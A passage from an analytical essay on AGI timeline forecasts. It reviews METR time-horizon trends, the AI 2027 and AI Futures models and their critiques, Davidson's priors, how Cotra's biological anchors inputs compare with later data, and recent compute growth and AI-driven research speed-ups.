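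The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the 80% horizons that the METR trend implies for the models these companies used, and got figures 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. He converted his METR-based figures from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores; METR did not measure them. He also answers critics who say that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If no one can meet a fifth of an office's requests, no AI can exceed 80% there. Even so, the 46% figure alone leaves a gap of more than tenfold.

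Models are similarly weak at tasks that need judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

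A shorter horizon on messy work need not delay AGI by much. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, but it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined. If messy work has a horizon 100 times shorter and the same doubling time, it is 6.6 doublings behind, a lag of two years at the recent pace or three and a half at the long-run pace. Naam disputes that the doubling time is the same. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference persists, the lag will keep growing.

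### The AI 2027 timeline model and titotal's critique

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. One of the forecasting models behind it extended METR's trend in time horizons until AI became a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers many times faster. With middle values for every input, the forecast date was January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if their growth stayed exponential.

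In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a detailed critique, mainly of the accelerating version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by a fixed date. The present horizon then hardly affects the forecast. Ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44, so an AI that starts with a horizon a thousand times shorter, and therefore needs ten more doublings, reaches the same level only 11 months later. If every doubling took 5 months, it would get there 50 months later.

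Titotal argued that neither the data nor the forecasters' reasoning justified this curve, and that many curves fit the same few points but give very different forecasts. Titotal also found that the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research did not fit past progress when run backwards.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of this, including the problem with the research speed-up, but defended the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI exists, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. The argument is valid, but it does not show when the acceleration starts. METR had tested a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, using models from 2019 to early 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better. The faster growth since then could be the start of the acceleration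 or a temporary effect of more reinforcement learning. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought the temporary effect more likely.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The group replaced its forecasting model at the end of December 2025. The new AI Futures Model still starts from METR's time-horizon trend, now for 80% success, and a guess at the horizon AI would need to do all the coding at a company building AGI. It relates horizons to effective compute rather than calendar time, so progress slows if growth in compute or staff slows. It also assumes that AI speeds up its own development, as Davidson's takeoff model does.

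The model's first milestone is an automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. A company would then no longer need human researchers. The model then simulates how fast AI improves itself, but links this only roughly to abilities outside AI research.

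The forecasters still needed to know how much effective compute each milestone takes. They thought that by 2025 the performance of AI systems was better evidence about this than comparisons with the brain. But they also wrote that the older forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had held up surprisingly well.

With middle inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. Very little of the change came from new evidence about AI. About two of the five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before it can do all the coding. The old model had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for computers to run experiments, and revised estimates of the horizon trend and other inputs each added about a year.

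| Forecast made | Who or what | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* model, accelerating growth | Superhuman coder | January 2027 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* model, exponential growth | Superhuman coder | September 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median | Superhuman AI researcher | 2031 |
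| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters in the group's update | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The last revision did come from new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, they had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model.

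They then made several simple extrapolations, for example from how much of Anthropic's research AI already does and how much researchers say it helps them. These put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also looked at only the simulations with the 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless developers deliberately slow down.

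This relies heavily on one estimate of one company. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and Anthropic had METR redact the most persuasive evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. The February 2027 date is even weaker because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If events have fallen outside the model's likely range, the model may be wrong in ways that also make the matching simulations unreliable. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed a recent Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but judged it unlikely that Mythos could fully automate AI research.

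### Base rates and expert panels

Davidson tried to forecast AGI with almost no information about AI. His 2021 work on semi-informative priors uses only how long and how intensively people have tried to build it. In the simplest version, each year since the field began in 1956 is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial Davidson would have put that chance at about 1 in 300, judging from other ambitious research goals. Every failure lowers the estimate, and after n failed years the chance of success within the next m years is:

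m / (299 + n + m)

By 2020, 64 yearly trials had failed to produce AGI, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4%. Counting researchers or computation instead of years raises this probability, because recent years contain far more effort than early ones. Davidson's central estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

The method is a useful starting point for someone who distrusts every argument about AGI. But it leaves out everything AI has achieved, so a field with equal effort since 1956 and no results would get the same forecast.

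Experts can take those achievements into account, but their answers depend on how the question is framed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, though the two are similar in meaning.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The assumption makes both dates earlier because it excludes forecasts that AI will reach this level later or never. Requiring AI to succeed in every such occupation makes the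 dates later, since a single occupation can delay the milestone.

Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that something similar will exist before 2028. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. But the panel expected AGI in the late 2040s, so to agree with Lifland and colleagues it would need to change its mind about much more than one company's rate of progress.

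### Whether these methods escape the crossing objection

Yudkowsky objected that forecasters know how fast compute is growing but not how fast the compute needed for AGI is falling. A trend in measured ability reflects both. If someone finds a method that needs a thousand times less compute, AI systems improve and their time horizons rise, so the forecaster does not have to estimate the effect separately. The forecast still depends on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues pointed out, and new methods may not keep arriving at the past rate.

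The level of ability that amounts to AGI remains unknown. Kokotajlo did not know whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for an automated coder, or whether it would need a horizon of 100 years. Those horizons differ by a factor of 1,200, which moves the date in the table of extrapolations above by 3 years at the fast rate and 5.5 at the slow one. By comparison, Cotra's median requirements ranged over 13 orders of magnitude, and her dates over 70 years. This comparison makes the time-horizon method look somewhat better than it is, because even a horizon of 100 years on tidy software tasks might not bring the judgement that other work requires.

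An ability threshold is also easier to test. Nothing observable happened when supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. When AI systems reached a time horizon of about a week on METR's tasks, researchers could give them ordinary office work and see that they fell short. This showed that a one-week horizon is not enough for AGI, and researchers can repeat the test when the horizon reaches a month.

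Forecasters could still escape a failed prediction by raising the threshold each time AI reaches it. The AI Futures Project has made that harder for itself by defining its superhuman researcher by whether a company would dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI. The November forecast will have been wrong if the leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027 and have not deliberately slowed down.

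## How the 2020 forecast compares with what happened

Cotra's biological anchors report put the median date for affordable transformative AI (TAI) at about 2050. In his 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. He may be right, but nobody can check the date until TAI arrives. The forecasts behind it are easier to check because Cotra gave figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and researchers have since estimated all three.

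### The inputs

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. That was too high by a factor of about two, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a frontier run at about $500 million in 2026. Superforecasters did much worse, as developers passed their prediction for 2050 about 25 years early. A comment on Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that in 2022 they predicted the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

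Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. That rate was close to the actual one, but her starting price was too high. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. At the rate she assumed, prices would take about eight years to fall that far.

Neither Cotra nor Davidson included the length of training runs as a separate input. A developer who runs the same chips for six months instead of three doubles the compute without buying more chips. Cotra's method partly accounts for this because her budget covers operations rather than chips, so a longer run uses more of it. As of early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that spending grew 2.6x a year and computation per dollar about 1.35x. Together these give 3.5x a year, but Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier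 runs grew about 4.6x. Longer runs could explain the remaining factor of 1.3, but so could an error in the price trend, which varies with the years chosen.

Cotra's errors in budget and price partly cancel. A budget of $1 billion at her 2025 price buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest runs now probably use more than 10²⁶. This is very good for a five-year forecast in a field where training compute was growing severalfold a year.

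Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much worse. She assumed the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year, while Alexander uses an estimate of 3.0. Over five years, progress at 1.3x a year reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of about 4, while progress at 3x reduces it by a factor of about 240.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
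| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | About $500 million in 2026 |
| Computation per dollar | Grows 1.3x a year from 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 | Grows 1.35x to 1.5x a year from a start nearly ten times higher |
| Length of training runs | No separate input | Perhaps grows 1.3x a year |
| Compute of the largest run | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | Probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2x to 1.4x a year | About 3x a year, with wide uncertainty |

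### What faster growth does to the date

Alexander took his measurements from John Crox, who reran Davidson's takeoff model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. Alexander multiplied growth of 3.6x a year in physical compute by 3.0x for algorithms and got 10.7x a year for effective compute. Crox used 4x to 5x for physical compute and got about 12x.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 2.5x a year over the long run, not 3.6x as Alexander writes. He gives the same 3.6x for measured physical compute. Davidson's settings were about 1.9x for physical compute and 1.3x for algorithms, which multiply to 2.5x. Cotra's inputs imply about 5x a year until 2025, while budgets rise to $1 billion, and about 2.5x after that.

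The difference matters when deciding what went wrong. The table shows how long it takes to close a gap of ten orders of magnitude, which is slightly smaller than the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

| Growth in effective compute | Source | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | Davidson's settings, and Cotra's after 2025 | 25 years |
| 3.6x a year | Alexander's figure for what they expected | 18 years |
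| 4.7x a year | Davidson's settings with physical compute corrected to 3.6x | 15 years |
| 5.7x a year | Davidson's settings with algorithms corrected to 3.0x | 13 years |
| 10.7x a year | Both corrections | 10 years |

Davidson's model underestimated growth in physical compute nearly as much as it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra got physical compute about right up to 2025, so Alexander can fairly blame algorithms alone for the error in those years. But she expected growth in physical compute to drop to 1.9x a year from 2025, and there is little sign of such a sharp slowdown yet.

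Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers, but faster growth accounts for only about half of the change from the original forecast. The model's central run originally gave 2040 (Davidson's median across many simulations was 2043), and the new growth rates alone moved this to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute needed for AGI from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², because he judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. He then allowed for slower growth in spending and described scenarios in which full automation arrives between 2026 and 2035, with a mean of 2030.

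Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. With only its growth rates corrected, Davidson's model gives the mid-2030s. Moving the date forward to 2030 depends on Crox's guess about how much research AI could do in 2024. His most aggressive scenario, full automation by the end of 2026, is about to prove wrong.

### Why AlexNet was a poor guide

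Cotra's main source, a study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Software for a standard kind of optimisation problem had improved slightly faster over 21 years. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, a factor of about 1.3 a year.

This adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it caused the smaller part of the error. Even if she had kept 1.7x, the gap in the table would have taken 20 years to close.

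The larger problem was that matching AlexNet is a fixed, easy task, while the most advanced systems move on to harder ones. Alexander argues that researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for this task, whereas harder tasks leave more room to improve. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had themselves found faster progress on some language and game-playing systems.

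*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests a further reason, since it found that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. The paper estimates by extrapolation that the improvements it could account for between 2012 and 2023 together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 20 in a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 3,360 in a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Two changes account for 88% of that larger saving, measured in orders of magnitude. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to Transformers. The other is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into model size. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small runs but increasingly different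 ones as runs get larger.

A test like Hernandez and Brown's would miss much of this. Each improvement to the classifiers reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, so the later measurements came from smaller and smaller training runs, even though developers were scaling theirs up.

The paper also suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If developers train larger and larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each input, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at about double.

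Cotra needed the rate of progress relative to the methods of 2020, which already included Transformers. Without the switch from LSTMs, the paper's estimate of the saving by 2023 falls from 3,360x to less than 10x. Even if all of that came after 2020, it amounts to 2.1x a year, well above Cotra's 1.3x and well below Alexander's 3.0x. However, the paper leaves out improvements in training data and everything after 2023, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cites an estimate that the first reasoning models were worth a tenfold increase in training compute.

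These figures are rough because they are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. But the choice between 2.1x and 3.0x makes little difference here. With physical compute growing 3.6x a year, the gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in 11 years at 2.1x and in 10 years at 3.0x. Either rate implies that Cotra's was much too slow.

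### Which anchors training runs have passed

The simplest brain-based estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI is the computation one brain does by age 32, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 20 times that much in 2023 and was not transformative. This fits Cotra's view that the estimate was far too low, which is why she had raised it to 10²⁸ FLOP.

No training run is known to have reached any of her adjusted medians in physical compute. But those medians assume 2020 methods, so they should be compared with effective compute. The table shows how fast algorithms must have improved since 2020 for a 2026 run of 10²⁶ FLOP to have passed each median.

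| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Algorithmic progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustment | 10²⁴ | None |
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2.2x a year |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 7x a year |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 18x a year |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 26x a year |

If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, AI has passed the lifetime anchor but is still more than two orders of magnitude short of the short-horizon anchor. At 10x a year, it would have passed both. When AI passes an anchor without becoming transformative, that anchor's probability should move to the higher ones, which makes the forecast later. Fast algorithmic progress therefore brings the remaining anchors closer but is also evidence against the lowest ones. The lifetime anchor had a weight of only 5%, so ruling it out changes little, but ruling out both anchors would remove a quarter of Cotra's distribution.

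Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor for a different reason. He argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so AGI must need a longer horizon. But he confuses the time horizon METR measures in finished models with Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes training. A model can learn largely by predicting the next word and still complete a task that takes a person hours. If anything, such successes make short training horizons look more promising.

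### Cotra's revisions

Cotra shortened her timeline by about ten years in her 2022 update, before ChatGPT came out. Her most important reason was that she had set the bar for transformative AI too high. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because that would quickly lead to AI that could do the rest. For example, if people working alone would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made the field ten times faster, it would take one year.

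This also made long training horizons less likely. In 2020 Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would be very expensive. An AI that automates AI research might not need that ability, because it would mostly write code similar to what it had seen in training. She therefore gave explicit weight to simply scaling up a language model with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her original short-horizon anchor.

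Some of Cotra's evidence suggested a later date for AGI. She was surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models. The Chinchilla result also implied that a model the size of the brain would need more data than she had assumed, and so more compute. A commenter found it strange that a more compute-efficient way to train models should make AGI look further off. It does so only because Cotra took the size of the model from the brain and kept it fixed, which is a weakness of basing the forecast on the brain. If she had fixed the level of performance instead, the same discovery would have made her forecast date earlier.

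Cotra moved her median by a decade without correcting the measured rate of algorithmic progress, the input that Alexander blames. She did expect more investment and automated research to speed that progress up. A commenter asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested that it doubled every year.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Cotra's forecast |
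|---|---|---|
| 2020 | TAI | 15% by 2036, 50% by 2050 |
| 2022 | TAI, with a lower bar | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040, 60% by 2050 |
| 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% by about 2036 |
| March 2026 | AI does all AI research and development | About 10% by the end of 2026, and much more likely within three to five years |

The 2023 forecast comes from *AI Timelines*, a discussion in which Kokotajlo gave a median of 4 years, Cotra 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, 40. In a later comment, Cotra gave a 50% chance of reaching a milestone well short of TAI by 2031 or 2032, and said she now deferred heavily to engineers who work with the most advanced AI systems.

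Cotra's forecasts have moved earlier, but it is hard to say by how much because the milestones have changed. In March 2026 she wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend she could extend to rule out fully automated AI research soon. She also guessed that by the end of the year AI would reach a time horizon of more than 100 hours on the kind of software task METR uses. That guess may prove too high, since METR's November figure was about one work week, on a new and longer set of tasks.

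### Whether one wrong input explains the error

Alexander thinks the method was sound. Cotra expected AI to improve mainly through more compute, at a steady and measurable rate. Many people doubted this at the time, but so far it has happened. He adds that with the right figure for algorithmic progress, her model would have given roughly the dates forecasters give now.

One of his critics replies that reasoning models are just the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted when he said AGI's builders would use compute differently. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much compute as training GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting the model compute for longer when it answers, and Cotra's formula has no term for the extra compute used to answer.

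A defender of the report answered that letting models compute for longer cannot replace larger training runs for long, because running the model eventually costs more than a person. The estimated tenfold gain also suggests that the change was modest on Cotra's scale. Effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year at the measured rate, and her model had to cover ten or more. Yudkowsky expected a change of method to make her calculation irrelevant. Reasoning models are a good example of the kind of change he had in mind, but so far they have not had that effect.

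Other critics object to how Cotra combined her estimates. Combining rough estimates often works well enough when their errors are small and independent. For example, multiplying five inputs that are each wrong by a factor of two typically gives a result that is wrong by a factor of less than five. But Cotra's anchors ranged over 13 orders of magnitude, and averaging them does not help if none is a good guide. The extreme anchors largely cancel out, but that does not make the middle of the forecast trustworthy. One critic compared it to a growth forecast that looks sensible only because a 10% chance of the Second Coming offsets a 10% chance of aliens bringing new technology.

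The critics are right that Alexander's verdict is premature. Researchers have corrected the growth rates in Cotra's model, but they have not measured how much compute TAI needs. If effective compute passes her medium-horizon anchor in the 2030s and TAI does not follow, the method will have failed for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

Some suspect that social pressure influenced the 2020 forecast, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose a different rate, because the study she used was the only one of its kind on modern AI. But she had plenty of room elsewhere in the model, and her 2022 update took ten years off the median mostly by changing those other parts. Cotra herself wrote that she had an incentive to update too slowly, because a large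 revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable. None of this proves that pressure affected the 2020 forecast, and proof would be hard to find.

Yudkowsky blames Open Philanthropy more than Cotra for giving the report its authority. In his 2025 post and the discussion below it, he argues that saying "I don't know" would have been better than publishing a detailed wrong answer. Someone familiar with the organisation's decisions replied that most of its AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at scenarios with timelines under 30 years. If so, the report influenced Open Philanthropy's spending less than Yudkowsky assumes.

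### Early warnings about sensitivity

Two critics had noticed that the forecast depended heavily on a few numbers. One of them, the blogger nostalgebraist, argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law would continue, since with enough growth in compute even rerunning evolution becomes feasible. He also mentioned briefly that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers and was the part she had spent the least time on. The Moore's Law assumption has not been a problem so far, but the forecast of algorithmic progress was her largest error.

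About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also criticized the model for using single values for the rate of algorithmic improvement and for hardware prices.

A simple calculation would have supported both of them. At growth of 2.5x a year, raising the compute requirement by a factor of ten delays the date by 2.5 years. Changing algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3x a year brings the date forward by 12 years when the gap is ten orders of magnitude. That change moves the date as much as an error of nearly five orders of magnitude in the requirement, which was the subject of most of the report. Cotra also published an aggressive version and let readers change the inputs, but her main forecast gave less than a 10% chance of TAI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

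### Whether TAI could still arrive around 2050

Cotra's date may still turn out to be right under her own definition. In the 2021 interview *Forecasting transformative AI*, she said that TAI would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25, which means growth of about 30% a year. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that this definition is much more demanding than the one many people have in mind when they call her forecast wrong. AI could do most office work in 2032 while growth stayed far below 30%, if factories, construction and other physical work held growth back.

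Slow adoption alone would not postpone TAI, because TAI is defined by how fast the economy would grow if people used AI wherever it was profitable. A gap of 20 years between automated AI research and TAI is also hard to reconcile with Cotra's later views, since by 2022 she expected one to lead to the other quite quickly.

Another commenter doubted that Yudkowsky's predictions had held up better. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which the commenter took to imply a median of about late 2028. Yudkowsky says his reply to Cotra was that neither of them knew the date, and he called her estimate too late only because people asked which way it was wrong. If TAI arrives in the early 2040s, Cotra's estimate of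 2052 and the 2030 date in Yudkowsky's bet will have been off by about the same number of years.

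## What growth in compute now implies for timelines

The date of AGI depends partly on how fast the supply of compute grows and how developers use it, even if we set aside comparisons with the brain. Developers' total spending has grown enormously since 2020, and the largest training run has become a small part of it.

### Growth rates in late 2026

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grows about 3x a year. The world supply of AI chips grows more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by You, found that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

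The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that growth with a 2.6× increase in the chips' arithmetic. Agents also need memory and fast connections between chips, and these have improved too.

The table combines these figures with the rates from Epoch AI's dashboard.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
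| Compute of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5x |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5x |
| Computation per dollar for AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x |
| World capacity for running agents, over one year | 4.6x |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x |

These rates cannot all last. If Anthropic's spending grows 4x a year and each dollar buys 1.49x as much computing power as the year before, its computing power grows about 6x a year, while the world's supply grows about 2.5x. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would have all of it in under three years.

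### Where the compute goes

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the compute used had usually been too high.

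Kaplan's figure is about one-fortieth of what the trend implies for mid-2026. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, and growth of 5x a year from there gives nearly 4 × 10²⁷ by then.

Anthropic's largest models may be closer to the trend. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" means Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, could have used more. Other companies may also use more. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026).

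Even a training run on the usual scale, at the $500 million that Bengio and colleagues estimated, would cost only about a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. The rest has to cover serving customers, running experiments and training other models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for tracking AI development, one of which is how compute is divided.

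OpenAI's data show how much a model can improve without better pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss (its error in predicting text) as the earlier GPT-4o, but it scored 149 on a scale of general capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

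Pretraining has since started to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The test data came from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI admits there was little of it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement.

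### Compute against algorithms

Ho and colleagues' estimate offers an outside comparison with Kaplan's account. To compare models from different years, Ho and colleagues had to combine benchmarks, but few models had been run on all of them. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from whatever scores were available. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this puts every model on one scale even when each has been run on only some of the benchmarks.

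The estimate that algorithms contributed about 6x a year is the improvement left over after accounting for growth in training compute, so it depends on knowing how much compute the models used. If training compute grew 5x a year, effective compute grew about 30x a year. But if outsiders overestimated the compute used in later runs, and it really grew only 2x a year, algorithms must have contributed 15x a year to produce the same improvement.

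A forecast that extends the total growth gives the same date in both cases, but it depends much less on training compute in the second. In that case, algorithms provide four fifths of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, compared with just over half if the rates are 5x and 6x. Kaplan's account fits the second case better.

Any division of progress between compute and algorithms is somewhat artificial, because some methods help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient, but at the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the gain appears only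 because compute grew. Davidson thinks this bias is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he suspects they do.

The definition of effective compute affects the result too. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it by how much more compute the old methods would need if a team had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Less time to adapt would make the new methods look better.

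A further difficulty is that researchers use compute to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, and doubling compute alone raises it by 37%. An algorithm that took thousands of experiments to find counts as algorithmic progress, even though much of what went into finding it was compute. Kaplan can therefore say without contradiction that algorithms dominated recent gains and that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

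### Whether AI is speeding up its own research

If AI does more of the research labour, algorithms can improve faster without extra compute. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of this, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, staffing and compute. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio.

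Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was still confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

Doubling the pace of progress requires a surprisingly large change in research. Suppose effective compute used to grow 18x a year, 3x from training compute and 6x from algorithms. At twice the pace, one year brings as much progress as two years did, so effective compute grows 18 × 18, or 324x, a year. If training compute still grows 3x, algorithms have to contribute 108x.

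On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.6 times their earlier pace, within the 2.5 to 3 range that Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Because experiments also need compute, she calculates that AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by even more, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x.

A hundredfold improvement in algorithms in a year is a lot to infer from benchmark scores, and critics have offered other explanations. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for that extra compute would reduce AI's share of the speed-up from METR's 80% to less than half. He infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, but its rapidly growing budget makes the idea plausible. METR's conclusion about training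 compute does not rule out an increase in compute for experiments.

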